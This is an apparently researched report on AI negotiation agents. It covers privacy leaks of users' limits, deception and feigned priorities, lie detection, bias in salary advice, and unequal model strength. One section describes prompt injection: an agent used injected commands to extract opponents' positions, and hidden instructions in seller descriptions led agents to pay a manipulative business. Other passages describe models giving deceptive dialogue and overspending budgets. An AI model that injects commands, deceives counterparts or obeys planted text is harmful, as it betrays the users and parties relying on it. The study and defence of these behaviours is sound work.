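With profiles, the estimate rose by an average of $1.00 for each extra dollar in the target, and the mean error was $48. With confidential budgets, it rose by only $0.21, and the mean error was $92. Guessing $200 for every buyer would have given a mean error of about $117, so the improvement was large with profiles but modest with confidential budgets.

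Despite the slope of 1.00, the average estimate was too high at every level, and almost no estimate for the graduate student was below $50. A seller who charged each buyer the estimate would have lost many of the sales. The ranking was more reliable. When the researchers removed all dollar amounts from the transcripts, the average estimates stayed in the correct order, although the mean error rose to $331. The dialogue showed which buyers would pay more, and the prices quoted in it helped convert that into dollar estimates. A real seller would also have those prices.

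Alavi and Nozari also tested whether the estimates depended on buyers saying who they were. Another AI agent removed occupations, hobbies, possessions and similar details from the transcripts, and the slope fell only to 0.93. They conclude that the information comes from how a buyer shops. For example, the graduate student's agent expressed concern about a $40 price difference between two products, while the audiophile's asked about lossless sound. But the editing left some fairly direct clues, such as the $100 buyer's request, in one edited opening, for something "reasonably priced".

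All of these buyers were language models acting out profiles, so the estimates were compared with limits the researchers had assigned, not with what real consumers would pay. The researchers decided, for instance, that a music enthusiast in a comfortable career would pay $300. How closely the estimates matched depended on the description, with three different profiles written for the $300 level producing averages of $386, $290 and $480. Claude Haiku 4.5 played both the buyer and the seller and also made the estimates, and it may interpret its own portrayal of a graduate student more easily than it would interpret a real student.

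No equivalent study using transcripts of human buyers seems to have been published. CraigslistBargain couldn't support such a study because it doesn't record buyers' true limits. A good test would need to recruit real shoppers, ask them privately for their limits before they negotiate, and pay them in a way that rewards honest answers.

The study still suggests a precaution, which is to give the agent only a number instead of describing its user's job and habits. The agent then has less to act out, although it may also choose less suitable headphones. Alavi and Nozari argue that no instruction to the agent can stop the leak from profiles. They didn't test this directly, because none of the agents with profiles had instructions to hide how much price mattered. They propose having an intermediary turn the profile into a generic request before the seller sees it, but they didn't test that either.

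### Response times

Studies of people give better evidence that timing reveals a private limit than that wording does. In *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings*, Konovalov and Krajbich (2023) gave buyers private values and had them bargain with sellers in a laboratory. The seller named a price, and a buyer who refused it received one more offer, but any gains from a deal were smaller by then.

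A refusal alone reveals little about a buyer's limit in this game. If waiting for the second offer reduces both sides' gains by a fifth, then in theory a seller facing the buyers with limits from $100 to $200 opens at $145, and only those with limits above $175 accept. The others, including many who could have made a profit at $145, refuse and wait for the second price of $137.50.

The time buyers take to refuse a price can also reveal information about their limit. Konovalov and Krajbich found that buyers were slower to refuse when they were giving up a larger gain, probably because the decision was harder. A buyer who valued the item at 60 took longer to refuse a price of 40 than one who valued it at 50. When sellers could see the response times, they offered smaller price cuts after slow refusals.

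Buyers who knew that sellers were watching answered faster, but their response times still reflected their values. Rushing also led people to make more mistakes about which offers to take. Sellers who could watch the buyer from the start showed little sign of noticing response times when nothing drew their attention to them, a problem that software recording every timestamp wouldn't have.

The pattern also appears outside the laboratory. Cotet, Zhao and Krajbich (2025), in *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information*, found that people bargaining on eBay take hours longer to accept bad offers and to reject good ones. A single slow reply may only mean that someone was asleep, so the signal is more useful to a company that can compare many past negotiations. Negotiators can hide the signal by announcing when they will answer.

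### Concessions, and a defence that adds noise

A party's offers can also reveal its limit. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives the example of an agent buying health insurance for Alice, who can pay at most $3,000. The agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The shrinking steps suggest that it is approaching a limit near $3,000, even if encryption keeps the number secret.

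Rani's defence adds a random amount to each offer, with the largest changes in the early rounds. To measure the effect, Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations with limits between $2,000 and $8,000 and trained three kinds of model to infer the limit from the offers. An estimate counted as correct if it was within about $300 of the true limit, which is 5% of the range.

| | XGBoost | Random forest | Neural network |
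|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without noise | 81.7% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| Correct with noise | 38.5% | 40.2% | 32.5% |

Always guessing the middle of the range would be right about 10% of the time, so the noise removes much, but not all, of the leak.

The comparison starts from an unusually easy target. Without noise, the agent follows this rule:

offer in round t = first offer + (limit − first offer) × (t / T)^α

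Here T is the last round and α sets the pace of concession. When t reaches T, the offer equals the limit, so anyone who sees the last round can read the limit from it. The 82–83% therefore applies to an agent programmed to concede all the way to its limit if the talks last long enough. A careful human negotiator, or an agent that stops before its limit, would probably reveal less.

The defence has a similar weakness. Random noise could push an agent's offer above its user's limit, so Rani's software reduces any such offer to exactly the limit. In the last round, the offer before noise already equals the limit. Half of the time, the noise is positive and the agent offers exactly the limit; otherwise it offers slightly less. If a negotiation gets that far, an opponent who knows the method can make a very good guess at the limit.

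Rani acknowledges that this cap can reveal the limit and recommends using a public ceiling instead. The paper's formal privacy guarantee, under which similar limits should produce similar patterns of offers, assumes such a ceiling, but the experiments used the private limit. With a public ceiling of $3,500, however, the noise could lead Alice's agent to offer $3,100, which she can't pay. A safer agent might choose a random stopping point below her limit, but it would lose some deals.

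Even with a public ceiling, the guarantee would be very weak at the tested settings. Under a guarantee of ε, one limit can make a pattern of offers up to about e^ε times as likely as a similar limit does. The paper's formula gives a total ε of at least 28 for three rounds, which allows a ratio of more than a trillion. Rani concedes that the total may be large and relies instead on the measured accuracy of the three models, but they had trained only on negotiations without noise. A version of the neural network that adapted to the noise scored 34.1%, barely more than before, though a model built to look for the cap would be a tougher test.

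The noise also costs the buyer money. Rani reports a rise in "Nash surplus" from 0.890 to 0.908 as a small benefit, but the paper defines that measure as the final price divided by the limit, so a higher number is worse for a buyer. With a limit of $3,000, Alice would pay about $2,724 instead of $2,670. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal also fell, from 97.0% to 90.4%.

### Agents that reveal the information themselves

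Sometimes the other side doesn't need to infer a user's limit because the user's AI agent states it. In Liu's benchmark, 17 language models negotiated for simulated users and stated the user's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. One agent was seeking a credit from an internet provider that had offered $140. It asked for $165 but mentioned that the client would accept $145 or more, and got exactly $145. Sixteen of the 17 models stated the limit more often than they agreed to a deal that violated it. They mostly used the limit to decide what to accept but didn't keep it secret.

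*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of secrets. In its 200 scenarios, three to seven AI agents negotiate over matters such as budgets and admissions, and each agent has private information that affects what it needs. In one, a commissioner secretly needs an energy deal quickly because of a new data centre, and hints at the hurry by mentioning "urgent pressures". The table shows how much of the private information the agents revealed.

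| Model | Without an instruction to keep it private | With the instruction | With the instruction, revealed in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 10.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 8.0% |

The instruction named the private items and warned of penalties, but it reduced leakage by only 4 to 10 percentage points. GPT-5 agents leaked up to 35.1% without the instruction, although the paper's abstract says they had been told not to leak.

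Most of the leaks were hints, which take judgement to count. GPT-5 counted them by reading each conversation and answering whether it could infer a particular secret. The question stated the secret, which makes a vague remark look more revealing than it would to a negotiator who didn't know what to look for. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current rates may differ.

Juneja and colleagues found that models that leaked more tended to satisfy more of each task's requirements, which they describe as a trade-off between privacy and effectiveness. The pattern is weak, since they tested only five models and GPT-5 leaked the least but generally completed the most. The leaks didn't often lead to agreement either, as no model got every agent to accept a proposal in more than 13.5% of scenarios.

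Developers could prevent the most direct leaks by withholding the limit from the language model. A separate program could store the limit and give the model only the next offer to make. The model then couldn't state the limit, although the other party could still infer it from the model's concessions.

### When sharing information helps both sides

Secrecy can also lead to a worse deal or none. The job candidate and the employer miss a better deal if neither says what matters most to them, and in the pricing example, buyers with limits below $150 get no deal at all. But a party can share its priorities without revealing its limit. The candidate can say that remote days matter more than the start date without saying how good the second job offer is. Sharing priorities helps people find trades, while sharing a limit mainly helps them find out whether a deal is possible and otherwise mostly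 affects the price.

In principle, software could reveal only whether a deal is possible. Each side would enter its limit privately, and the program would reply yes or no. It would have to allow only one attempt, because a seller who could keep changing its number could use the answers to find the buyer's limit. If that limit were known to be between $100 and $200, seven answers would narrow it to a $1 range.

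Erdogan and colleagues compared two levels of disclosure in price negotiations between AI agents. The agents learned either only that a profitable deal existed or both sides' exact limits. With four messages, revealing the exact limits raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93.3%, but the deals became far less even. On a scale where 1 is an equal split and 0 gives everything to one side, the average fell from 0.84 to 0.24.

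Who benefited depended largely on the order of moves. With two messages, one agent makes an offer and the other can only accept or refuse. When GPT-5.1 agents knew both limits, sellers got 97.3% of the gain if they made that offer and 0.4% if they received it. With six messages, the figures were 74.5% and 32.6%. The seller in the pricing example takes the whole gain because it makes the only offer. If the buyer knew the seller's cost and could make a final offer of $100, the buyer would get the whole gain instead.

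Knowing other participants' exact limits can prevent trades. Erdogan and colleagues also ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each submitted one final price. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6% of the possible gains when they knew only how the other participants' limits ranked, but 64.1% when they knew the exact amounts. With the exact amounts, buyers offered less, sellers asked for more, and many profitable pairs failed to trade. A person who can make a second offer might recover from such a mistake.

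A buyer's alternatives also limit what a seller can charge. If a second seller offers the same item to everyone for $120, the first cannot charge more than that, even if it knows the buyer would pay more.

| | First seller's average profit | Buyers' average gain | Lost in missed trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits unknown, no rival | $25.00 | $12.50 | $12.50 |
| Limits known, no rival | $50.00 | $0 | $0 |
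| Limits unknown, rival at $120 | $16.00 | $32.00 | $2.00 |
| Limits known, rival at $120 | $18.00 | $32.00 | $0 |

When there is no rival, buyers who reveal their limits lose everything they would have gained, but they lose nothing when there is one. The same reasoning applies to the job candidate. An employer that learns the second offer is weak can offer less, but a candidate with a strong second offer may do better by mentioning it.

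## Counterparts who mislead the system

A candidate with a weak second offer has a reason to describe it as a strong one. Such misstatement is normal in price talks. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) worked out what a buyer and a seller would offer if each had a private limit and bargained as well as possible. In Yang and Nyarko's summary of the result, buyers understate what the item is worth to them and sellers overstate it. In the earlier example, the buyer who had a limit of $160 but wrote down about $148 was following this solution.

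Software can partly correct for understated and overstated limits, because the direction of the error is predictable. False priorities are harder to correct for, because only some people fake them and what they fake depends on what they think the other side wants.

### A feigned priority in the job talks

In the earlier example, the candidate said, "I could move on salary if I keep four remote days," and the employer's software raised the probability that the candidate cares most about remote work from 0.5 to 0.8. The calculation used a probability of only 0.15 that a candidate who cares most about salary would make this remark. But such a candidate might make it in order to "give up" the remote days later for more money.

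Suppose half of the salary-first candidates pretend to care most about remote work, and then speak exactly as those who do:

P(remark | salary first) = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.375

P(remote first | remark) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.5 × 0.375) ≈ 0.62

Software that doesn't account for the counterpart's pretence still outputs 0.8. A test on candid dialogues would not reveal the problem, because 0.8 is correct for those dialogues.

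The bluff can also backfire. This employer gives remote days a weight of only 0.1, so it might grant all four and hold the salary at $90k. Feigning a priority works best on an issue the other side is very reluctant to concede.

An estimator trained on candid, low-stakes dialogues like those in CaSiNo is vulnerable in the same way. Gratch, Nazari and Johnson note in *The Misrepresentation Game* (2016) that participants in many laboratory negotiations are much more truthful than theories of rational bargaining predict.

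*Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) tests what happens when parties declare false preferences. Each simulated agent swapped its top two priorities in the values it declared, while the dialogue still reflected the true order. Software that read the dialogue found slightly better deals than software that didn't, by 0.008 to 0.015 on the paper's welfare measure. On the real CaSiNo and DealOrNoDeal dialogues, reading the text brought no gain. The paper calls for corpora that document misrepresentation. Its own test doesn't cover practised liars, who would state the same false priorities in the dialogue.

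### The misrepresentation game

Gratch and colleagues define a game in which one side lies to get as much as possible while the other side still believes the deal is fair and efficient. In their example, a man and a woman divide three apples and three oranges. He values every piece of fruit at $5. She values apples at $10 each and oranges at nothing. If both are honest, he can take the oranges and one apple while she takes two apples, so each gets fruit they value at $20.

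If she claims to like all fruit equally, a different split looks fair. She takes the three apples and he takes the three oranges. He gets $15, half of what he thinks is available, and she gets $30.

A negotiator can mislead the other side by claiming to share its preferences, which Gratch and colleagues call the "fixed-pie lie". People often assume that the other side's interests are directly opposed to their own, so the lie confirms what they already expect. When the liar knows the other side's ranking of the issues and every issue has the same number of levels, this is provably the best lie available. The proof assumes that each side has only a ranking of the issues, that the issues are independent, and that the other side is truthful.

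In the job example, the candidate would claim to share the employer's weights of 0.6 for salary, 0.1 for remote days and 0.3 for the start date. A deal of $100k, four remote days and a July start is worth 0.75 to the candidate and 0.45 to the employer, but under the claimed weights it would appear to be worth only 0.55 to the candidate. An advisor that checks fairness by comparing the two sides' scores would compare 0.55 with 0.45 and rate the deal as fairly balanced.

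A negotiator who lies about preferences usually has to learn the other side's ranking of the issues first. Gratch and colleagues' simulated agent asks which of two issues matters more and then claims to have the same preference. With five issues, lying worked best once the agent had learned the whole ranking, but honesty sometimes did better when it had learned only part of it. Lying early is risky because an agent that claims to love apples before learning that the other side doesn't want them either may have to accept them.

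Gratch and colleagues tested whether people would believe the lie by asking 75 online participants to imagine negotiating over fruit. Everyone judged the same offer, and only the opponent's statements about its preferences differed.

| Opponent's statements | Accepted the offer | Fairness, out of 5 | Trust, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-pie lie | 88% | 3.73 | 3.15 |
| Honest | 58% | 2.81 | 3.04 |
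| None | 56% | 3.04 | 3.19 |

The lie made the offer more acceptable, and trust in the opponent barely changed. The groups were small and nobody had money at stake in the offer, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the result shows why a better opponent model doesn't necessarily protect its user. The participants judged the offer by what they believed the opponent wanted, and a support system with a false estimate of the opponent's preferences would evaluate offers in the same way.

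Language models can use this strategy too. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) gives an example in which two countries negotiate over a river. Country A cares most about irrigation, but claims that its farmers now grow drought-resistant crops and that it needs hydropower. Hydropower is Country B's top priority, so A can appear to make a sacrifice by conceding it. The paper scores such dialogues by how far the listener's beliefs end up from the truth, and describes this one, which scores 0.72, as largely deceptive.

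### Deceiving through an agent

People may be more willing to deceive when software does it for them. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) asked 741 people to rate whether they would authorise various tactics, from 1 (never) to 7 (certainly). Those who imagined programming an agent rated deceptive tactics 4.17 on average, compared with 3.86 for those who imagined negotiating themselves.

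More experienced negotiators also endorsed deception more, but this was clear only among people who imagined negotiating in person. When an agent would negotiate for them, novices were nearly as willing to use deception as experts. The scale includes withholding information and strategic displays of anger as forms of deception. Withholding averaged 5.1 and outright misrepresentation 3.7, so on average, people were more willing to have an agent withhold information than lie.

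In another experiment, 190 people rated the tactics before and after a ten-minute negotiation with an automated opponent. Endorsement fell from 4.30 to 3.99 after a fair opponent and rose from 4.10 to 4.32 after a tough one. The rise was not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two changes was. Rude language had no reliable effect. The tough opponents made extreme opening demands but never lied, so software that bargains hard may make its counterparts more willing to deceive next time. However, Mell and colleagues measured what people said they would authorise, not how often they lied.

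### Detecting lies in Diplomacy

Most research on detecting lies in negotiation dialogue uses Diplomacy, because players can record when they are lying. In a corpus of 12 games that Peskov and colleagues published in 2020, senders marked fewer than 5% of 17,289 messages as lies.

Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, built a detector that looks for offers that are too good to be true. It translates a message into the moves it proposes and uses CICERO, an AI that plays Diplomacy at a human level, to estimate three quantities:

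- how much the recipient would gain by going along, if the sender kept the promise
- how much the recipient would lose if the sender broke it
- how much the sender would gain from the recipient going along

A classifier combines these numbers with the text. The table gives the results for 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies. Precision is the share of flagged messages that were lies, and recall is the share of lies that the detector flagged.

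| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked whether the message is deceptive | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comparing promises with CICERO's predicted moves | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Neural network by Peskov and colleagues | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Wongkamjan and colleagues' detector | 0.95 | 0.24 |

The best detector flagged 20 messages and was wrong about one of them. Because it flagged so few, the 95% confidence interval for its precision runs from about 75% to nearly 100%. It missed 61 of the 80 lies, and 41 of those it missed contained no explicit proposal to analyse. On a second, much larger set of games, human reviewers confirmed 73% of its warnings. Llama found more than half of the 80 lies, but only by flagging 45.5% of all messages. Llama is a small model by current standards, and a stronger one might do much better.

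*PU-Lie* (Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) reports a macro F1 of 0.60 on the same corpus. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for lies and for truthful messages. A program that called every message truthful would score about 0.49, so 0.60 is a modest improvement.

Wongkamjan and colleagues' approach would be hard to apply to a job negotiation. CICERO can estimate how much harm a broken promise would do because the whole board is visible. The employer's software would need information about how much each deal is worth to the candidate, and a candidate who feigns a priority is hiding that information.

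Some misleading statements are true. *Artful paltering* defines paltering as the active use of truthful statements to mislead, and conjectures that people often prefer it to lying because they find it easier to justify to themselves. A candidate who truthfully says "a fully remote company contacted me last week" may have had no interest in the job, so checking whether the statement is true wouldn't help the employer.

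Evidence from other settings is more encouraging. *Predictive Models of Malicious Behavior in Human Negotiations* (Nazari and Gratch, 2016) studied a large corpus of face-to-face negotiations and found that dishonest negotiators win while seeming fair, but give off signals that software could detect. *Looking Into The Past* (2026), which studies a game with hidden roles, finds promise in using the dialogue before a message to help judge whether the message is deceptive.

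### Text aimed at the model

A counterpart can also hide instructions to the software in their messages. A language model receives those messages as part of its input and may treat the instructions as if they came from its own user. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with each other about 120,000 times. The agent that claimed the most value used injected commands to make opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions, then pushed back on any offer worse than those positions. The opposing agents' ratings of their experience with it were in the bottom 4% of the competition.

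The agent with the best combined results prepared thoroughly and had safeguards against revealing its strategy. It still claimed more value than about 93% of its rivals. All of the agents ran on one small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the attack's success may be weak evidence about current models.

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), AI agents shopped for simulated customers, and some businesses put fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals or hidden instructions into their descriptions. Resistance to this manipulation varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but hidden instructions often led agents running on GPT-4o and two small open models to send all their payments to the manipulative business. A seller could also exploit every model tested without misleading text by making the first proposal, which the agents chose 60% to 100% of the time.

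A counterpart can manipulate an AI system without giving it a command. *Market Signal Injection* (2026) manipulates AI pricing agents through the formatting and order of numbers and the commentary around them. According to the paper, researchers would have to test separately whether defences against hidden instructions also stop this kind of manipulation. In a negotiation, a counterpart could mislead the software with ordinary words if it rates priorities by how strongly they are worded, as MIND does.

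These experiments tested agents that take actions themselves, rather than tools that advise a person. Someone using an advisory tool can still reject a strange recommendation, but may not notice that a paragraph deep in an attached contract has changed the estimate behind the recommendation.

### When both sides know the dialogue is scored

If candidates learn that employers score their remarks, more of them will choose remarks for their effect on the score. Their software could test several drafts on a similar estimator and send the one that works best. The employer's software should then give such remarks less weight.

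| Share of salary-first candidates who pretend | Correct estimate that remote work comes first |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| A quarter | 0.70 |
| Half | 0.62 |
| All | 0.50 |

In the last row, the employer learns nothing from the remark. This also hurts candidates who really do care most about remote work, because they can no longer convince the employer just by saying so.

One defence is to compare what counterparts say with what they offer. If a candidate claims to care most about remote work but gives up remote days before conceding on salary, the claim is doubtful. Gratch and colleagues cite evidence that such mismatches can be a good sign of deception. But an honest candidate whose circumstances have changed would produce the same mismatch.

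Gratch and colleagues also suggest proposing the reverse of the liar's deal. The man can offer to take all the apples and leave the woman the oranges. If she liked all fruit equally, as she claims, she wouldn't mind. But this deal is worth nothing to her, so she has to either accept it or back away from her claim.

The employer can do something similar by asking the candidate to choose between two packages that the employer values about equally. The last column shows a candidate with weights of 0.8 for salary and 0.1 for each of the other issues.

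| Package | Employer | Remote-first candidate | Salary-first candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90k, four remote days, July | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| $100k, no remote days, June | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

A salary-first candidate who has pretended to care about remote work must give up 0.25 or drop the pretence. If half of the salary-first candidates who made the original remark choose the remote package anyway, choosing it raises the estimate from 0.62 to 0.76. The test is weaker if the choice isn't binding, because a pretender can pick the remote package and keep haggling. The test also can't identify a candidate with weights of 0.5 for salary and 0.4 for remote work, who would honestly prefer the remote package.

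Hidden instructions need different defences. Keeping the user's limit outside the language model, as in the earlier design, prevents the model from revealing it, but the other side can still distort the estimate. Showing the user which remarks changed the estimate would make some distortions easier to spot.

When the share of candidates who pretend is unknown, the software could show a range from 0.5 to 0.8 instead of a single figure of 0.8. This doesn't catch anyone lying, and a user may ignore a range that wide, but some advice is sound across the whole range. For example, the employer can safely offer $90k with four remote days and a July start, because that deal is worth 0.75 to the employer whether or not the candidate was pretending.

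## Unequal accuracy and unequal access

Even when nobody tries to mislead it, negotiation software can serve some people worse than others. It may misinterpret some speakers more often, or give two people in identical positions different advice because one has a woman's name. Even if it works equally well for every user, only one side may be able to afford the best version. A company could fix any one of these problems and still have the others.

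### Accuracy for different speakers

A single accuracy figure can hide a large gap between groups. Suppose software identifies the top priority of 80% of first-language speakers but only 50% of second-language speakers. If second-language speakers make up a tenth of the test, the overall accuracy is 77%, close to the figure for first-language speakers.

Tests of agreement tracking, deal forecasts and preference estimates mostly report overall figures. It is unclear whether anyone has published error rates for negotiation software by language, dialect, culture, gender or disability. Without those rates, nobody can say which groups get worse results, or how much worse.

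Many corpora are also too small or too uniform to provide accuracy figures for each group. A test would need about 290 people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 70% accuracy. In the 105 dialogues that Mannekote and colleagues used, GPT-3 had rewritten an employer's "are you sure you wouldnt rather be a programmer?" in standard English. A tracker trained on that corpus has few examples of missing apostrophes to learn from, and even fewer of dialect.

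KODIS, the corpus of disputes over a basketball jersey, is more varied. Hale and colleagues drew participants from more than 75 countries and found cultural differences in how they expressed emotion. These differences could affect forecasts that rely on anger as an early sign of failure. If one group expresses the same frustration more mildly, software that uses the same anger threshold for everyone would miss more of that group's failing disputes. The finding is a reason to test accuracy by culture, but it doesn't show that accuracy differs. KODIS has only about 32 dialogues per country on average, so researchers would have to combine countries into larger groups to run that test.

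Predictions based on timing or voice could also be less accurate for some users. Software that treats a slow refusal as a sign of a high limit could be wrong about someone who types with an assistive device or writes in a second language. A forecast based on pauses and quick replies could be wrong about someone who stammers. Only tests with these users could show whether such errors occur and how often.

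Translation can also remove evidence about tone before the software analyses a message. Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, tested ten translation systems on film and television dialogue in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. An AI judge checked each translation's literal meaning, tone and purpose, and social fit. Every system did best on literal meaning and worst on social fit. Google Translate's Korean version of one Indonesian remark about the past scored in the top quarter on a standard quality measure but met only two of 23 criteria, because it sounded too cold. In a negotiation, emotion-scoring software could wrongly label that coldness as annoyance.

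On difficult examples, the translation systems' success rate rose from 36% with only an instruction to 51% with context, structured guidance and notes on both cultures. The study didn't include negotiations, so it can't show how much translation affects a forecast.

### The same negotiation in English and Korean

Language can also change how simulated negotiators behave. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, Eom and Khandwekar (2026) had two copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash bargain over 12 Craigslist listings in English and in Korean, with the same items, price targets and rules in both languages. The researchers told some buyers to be cooperative and others to be headstrong, and gave the rest no such instruction. The table shows how often the agents reached agreement in 430 negotiations.

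| Buyer's instruction | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| None | 25.0% | 73.6% |
| Headstrong | 34.0% | 59.7% |
| All | 52.5% | 77.3% |

Buyers opened with almost the same offers in both languages, but sellers conceded more in Korean. The size of the gap between the languages depends heavily on the set-up. Many English-speaking buyers with no special instruction treated their private target as a hard limit and walked away. When Eom and Khandwekar repeated the experiment with Qwen3.7 Flash, the gap fell to 13.9 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0 to 28.7. They also translated the instructions, so the Korean word for "headstrong" may be stronger or weaker than the English one.

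Given this result, an advisor that chooses moves by simulating the rest of the conversation could treat the same firm offer as much riskier in English than in Korean, and so give users different advice depending on the language of the app. But Eom and Khandwekar warn against applying their results to human negotiators. No people took part, so the experiment can't provide the missing error rates for Korean or English speakers.

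### Salary advice that depends on who is asking

The evidence that AI advice varies with a user's identity is much better. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent language models 86,000 requests for advice on job negotiations and compared the answers for otherwise identical men and women.

In the first 6,000 requests, the candidates stated their gender and asked an open-ended question. The models recommended salaries $2,408 higher for men on average. The other 80,000 requests, sent to four models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini), signalled gender only through a first name and matching pronouns. These models had to name a target salary and a salary range, then rank 25 employment terms by priority. All four set higher targets for men, with gaps from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude. They also suggested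 wider salary ranges for men.

Across models, the gap between the average targets recommended to men and women ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations. If the recommendations roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man would get a higher target than a randomly chosen woman 54% to 65% of the time. A woman who asks once sees only her own target, so she can't tell whether a man would have got a higher one.

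The models also gave men and women different priorities. They ranked remote work, parental leave and flexible hours higher for women, and company shares, relocation help and severance pay higher for men. For remote work, the odds ratio was 2.32, so if half of the men's lists placed it above a certain rank, about 70% of the women's lists would too. The differences largely matched 500 American adults' views of which terms suit a breadwinner and which suit a caregiver.

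A wrong guess about priorities can leave someone with a worse deal. The earlier candidate, for example, cares mostly about salary. If software assumes from her name that she puts remote work first, it may steer her toward the package with four remote days, worth 0.15 to her, when the employer would also have accepted the higher-salary package, worth 0.40.

Women may value flexibility more on average, in which case the models are predicting real preferences. But Born and colleagues argue that applying a group average to someone who has said nothing about her own preferences is still discrimination, even if the average is accurate. Software has to guess what the employer wants, but it can ask its own users what they want instead of relying on an average. Asking doesn't solve the problem of the salary target, though, because many users request a target when they don't know what to aim for.

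Born and colleagues studied the advice but not how people used it, so the dollar gaps are not estimates of lost pay. However, they cite earlier research showing that people's expectations before a negotiation influence the result, so the advice could plausibly have some effect on pay.

An AI advisor should aim for different salaries when it works for opposite sides of a negotiation, but a candidate's gender is no reason to change its advice. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024) varied both the pronouns in its prompts and whether an employee or an employer was asking. Across four OpenAI models, average recommendations for employees and employers differed by $4,321 to $22,907.

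### How past pay becomes future advice

Born and colleagues' study doesn't identify the source of the gap, which could lie in the training data, later training on human feedback, or the instructions given to the models. Past pay is one possible source.

Suppose two groups of equally qualified candidates have settled for $100k and $94k on average. Software trained on those settlements predicts that new candidates will settle for their own group's average, and advises them to ask for 10% more than that. Each candidate then settles halfway between the request and the employer's offer.

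| | Higher-paid group | Lower-paid group |
|---|---|---|
| Average past settlement | $100,000 | $94,000 |
| Recommended request | $110,000 | $103,400 |
| New settlement if the employer offers everyone $90,000 | $100,000 | $96,700 |
| New settlement if the employer offers 10% less than the prediction | $100,000 | $94,000 |

If the employer makes everyone the same offer, the lower-paid group still ends up $3,300 behind, solely because the software advised its members to ask for less. Retraining the software on the new settlements would reduce the gap to about $1,800 in the next round. But if the employer uses the same predictions to set its offers, the gap never shrinks. The predictions are then always exactly right, so an accuracy test would show no errors.

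Deleting gender from the data may not help much, because software could infer it from a first name or reproduce the pay gap through a candidate's previous salary.

The settlements also don't show why one group got less. If its members asked for less, both groups should ask for $110,000. But if employers refused them more often, the same request might carry a greater risk of rejection for them, and candidates would want to know that before deciding. A developer could base the target on the pay range for the job and show any difference in risk separately. To estimate that difference, the developer would need to know how employers respond when both groups make the same request.

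### When one side has the better model

Even with unbiased advice, the side with the stronger model may have an advantage. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents negotiate prices for electronics, vehicles and property. With DeepSeek-R1 on both sides, buyers got an average of 6.1% off the retail price. When one of three weaker models replaced it as the buyer, the average discount fell to between 3.0% and 5.1%. When one of them replaced it as the seller, the discount rose to between 11.3% and 17.4%.

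In dollars, weaker buyers paid about 1% to 2% more, and weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less. These figures cover only 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, and expensive property dominates the averages. A small percentage of the price can be a large share of the amount in dispute. If a $1,000 product cost the seller $900, an extra 2% is $20, or a fifth of the $100 difference.

Weaker models also exceeded their users' budgets more often. The rate of purchases over budget was 11.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1, and the problem was worse for users with low budgets. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent with a $500 budget that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone.

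*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger tournament at Yale, in which five models played buyer and seller in every combination across 15,000 negotiations. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) says Yale featured an analysis with the same number of negotiations and models in December 2026, which appears to be the same study. The table gives each model's average share of the gain when a profitable deal was possible and the two sides reached one.

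| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% |

Suppose a seller would accept as little as $100 and a buyer would pay up to $200. Based on the average share of that $100 gap that buyers won with each model, this buyer would pay about $153 using o3 and $176 using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sellers had an advantage because they named the first price. Even when o3 played both sides, the seller got 67.7% of the gap.

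The stronger models won without risking more failed talks. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its limit, then conceded quickly enough to close 95.6% of possible deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest among the buyers but had the lowest agreement rate, 86.4%. When no profitable deal existed, o3 as buyer still got GPT-4.1 to sell below its own limit 11.5% of the time. The models date from 2025, so the ranking is no longer a guide to which one to choose.

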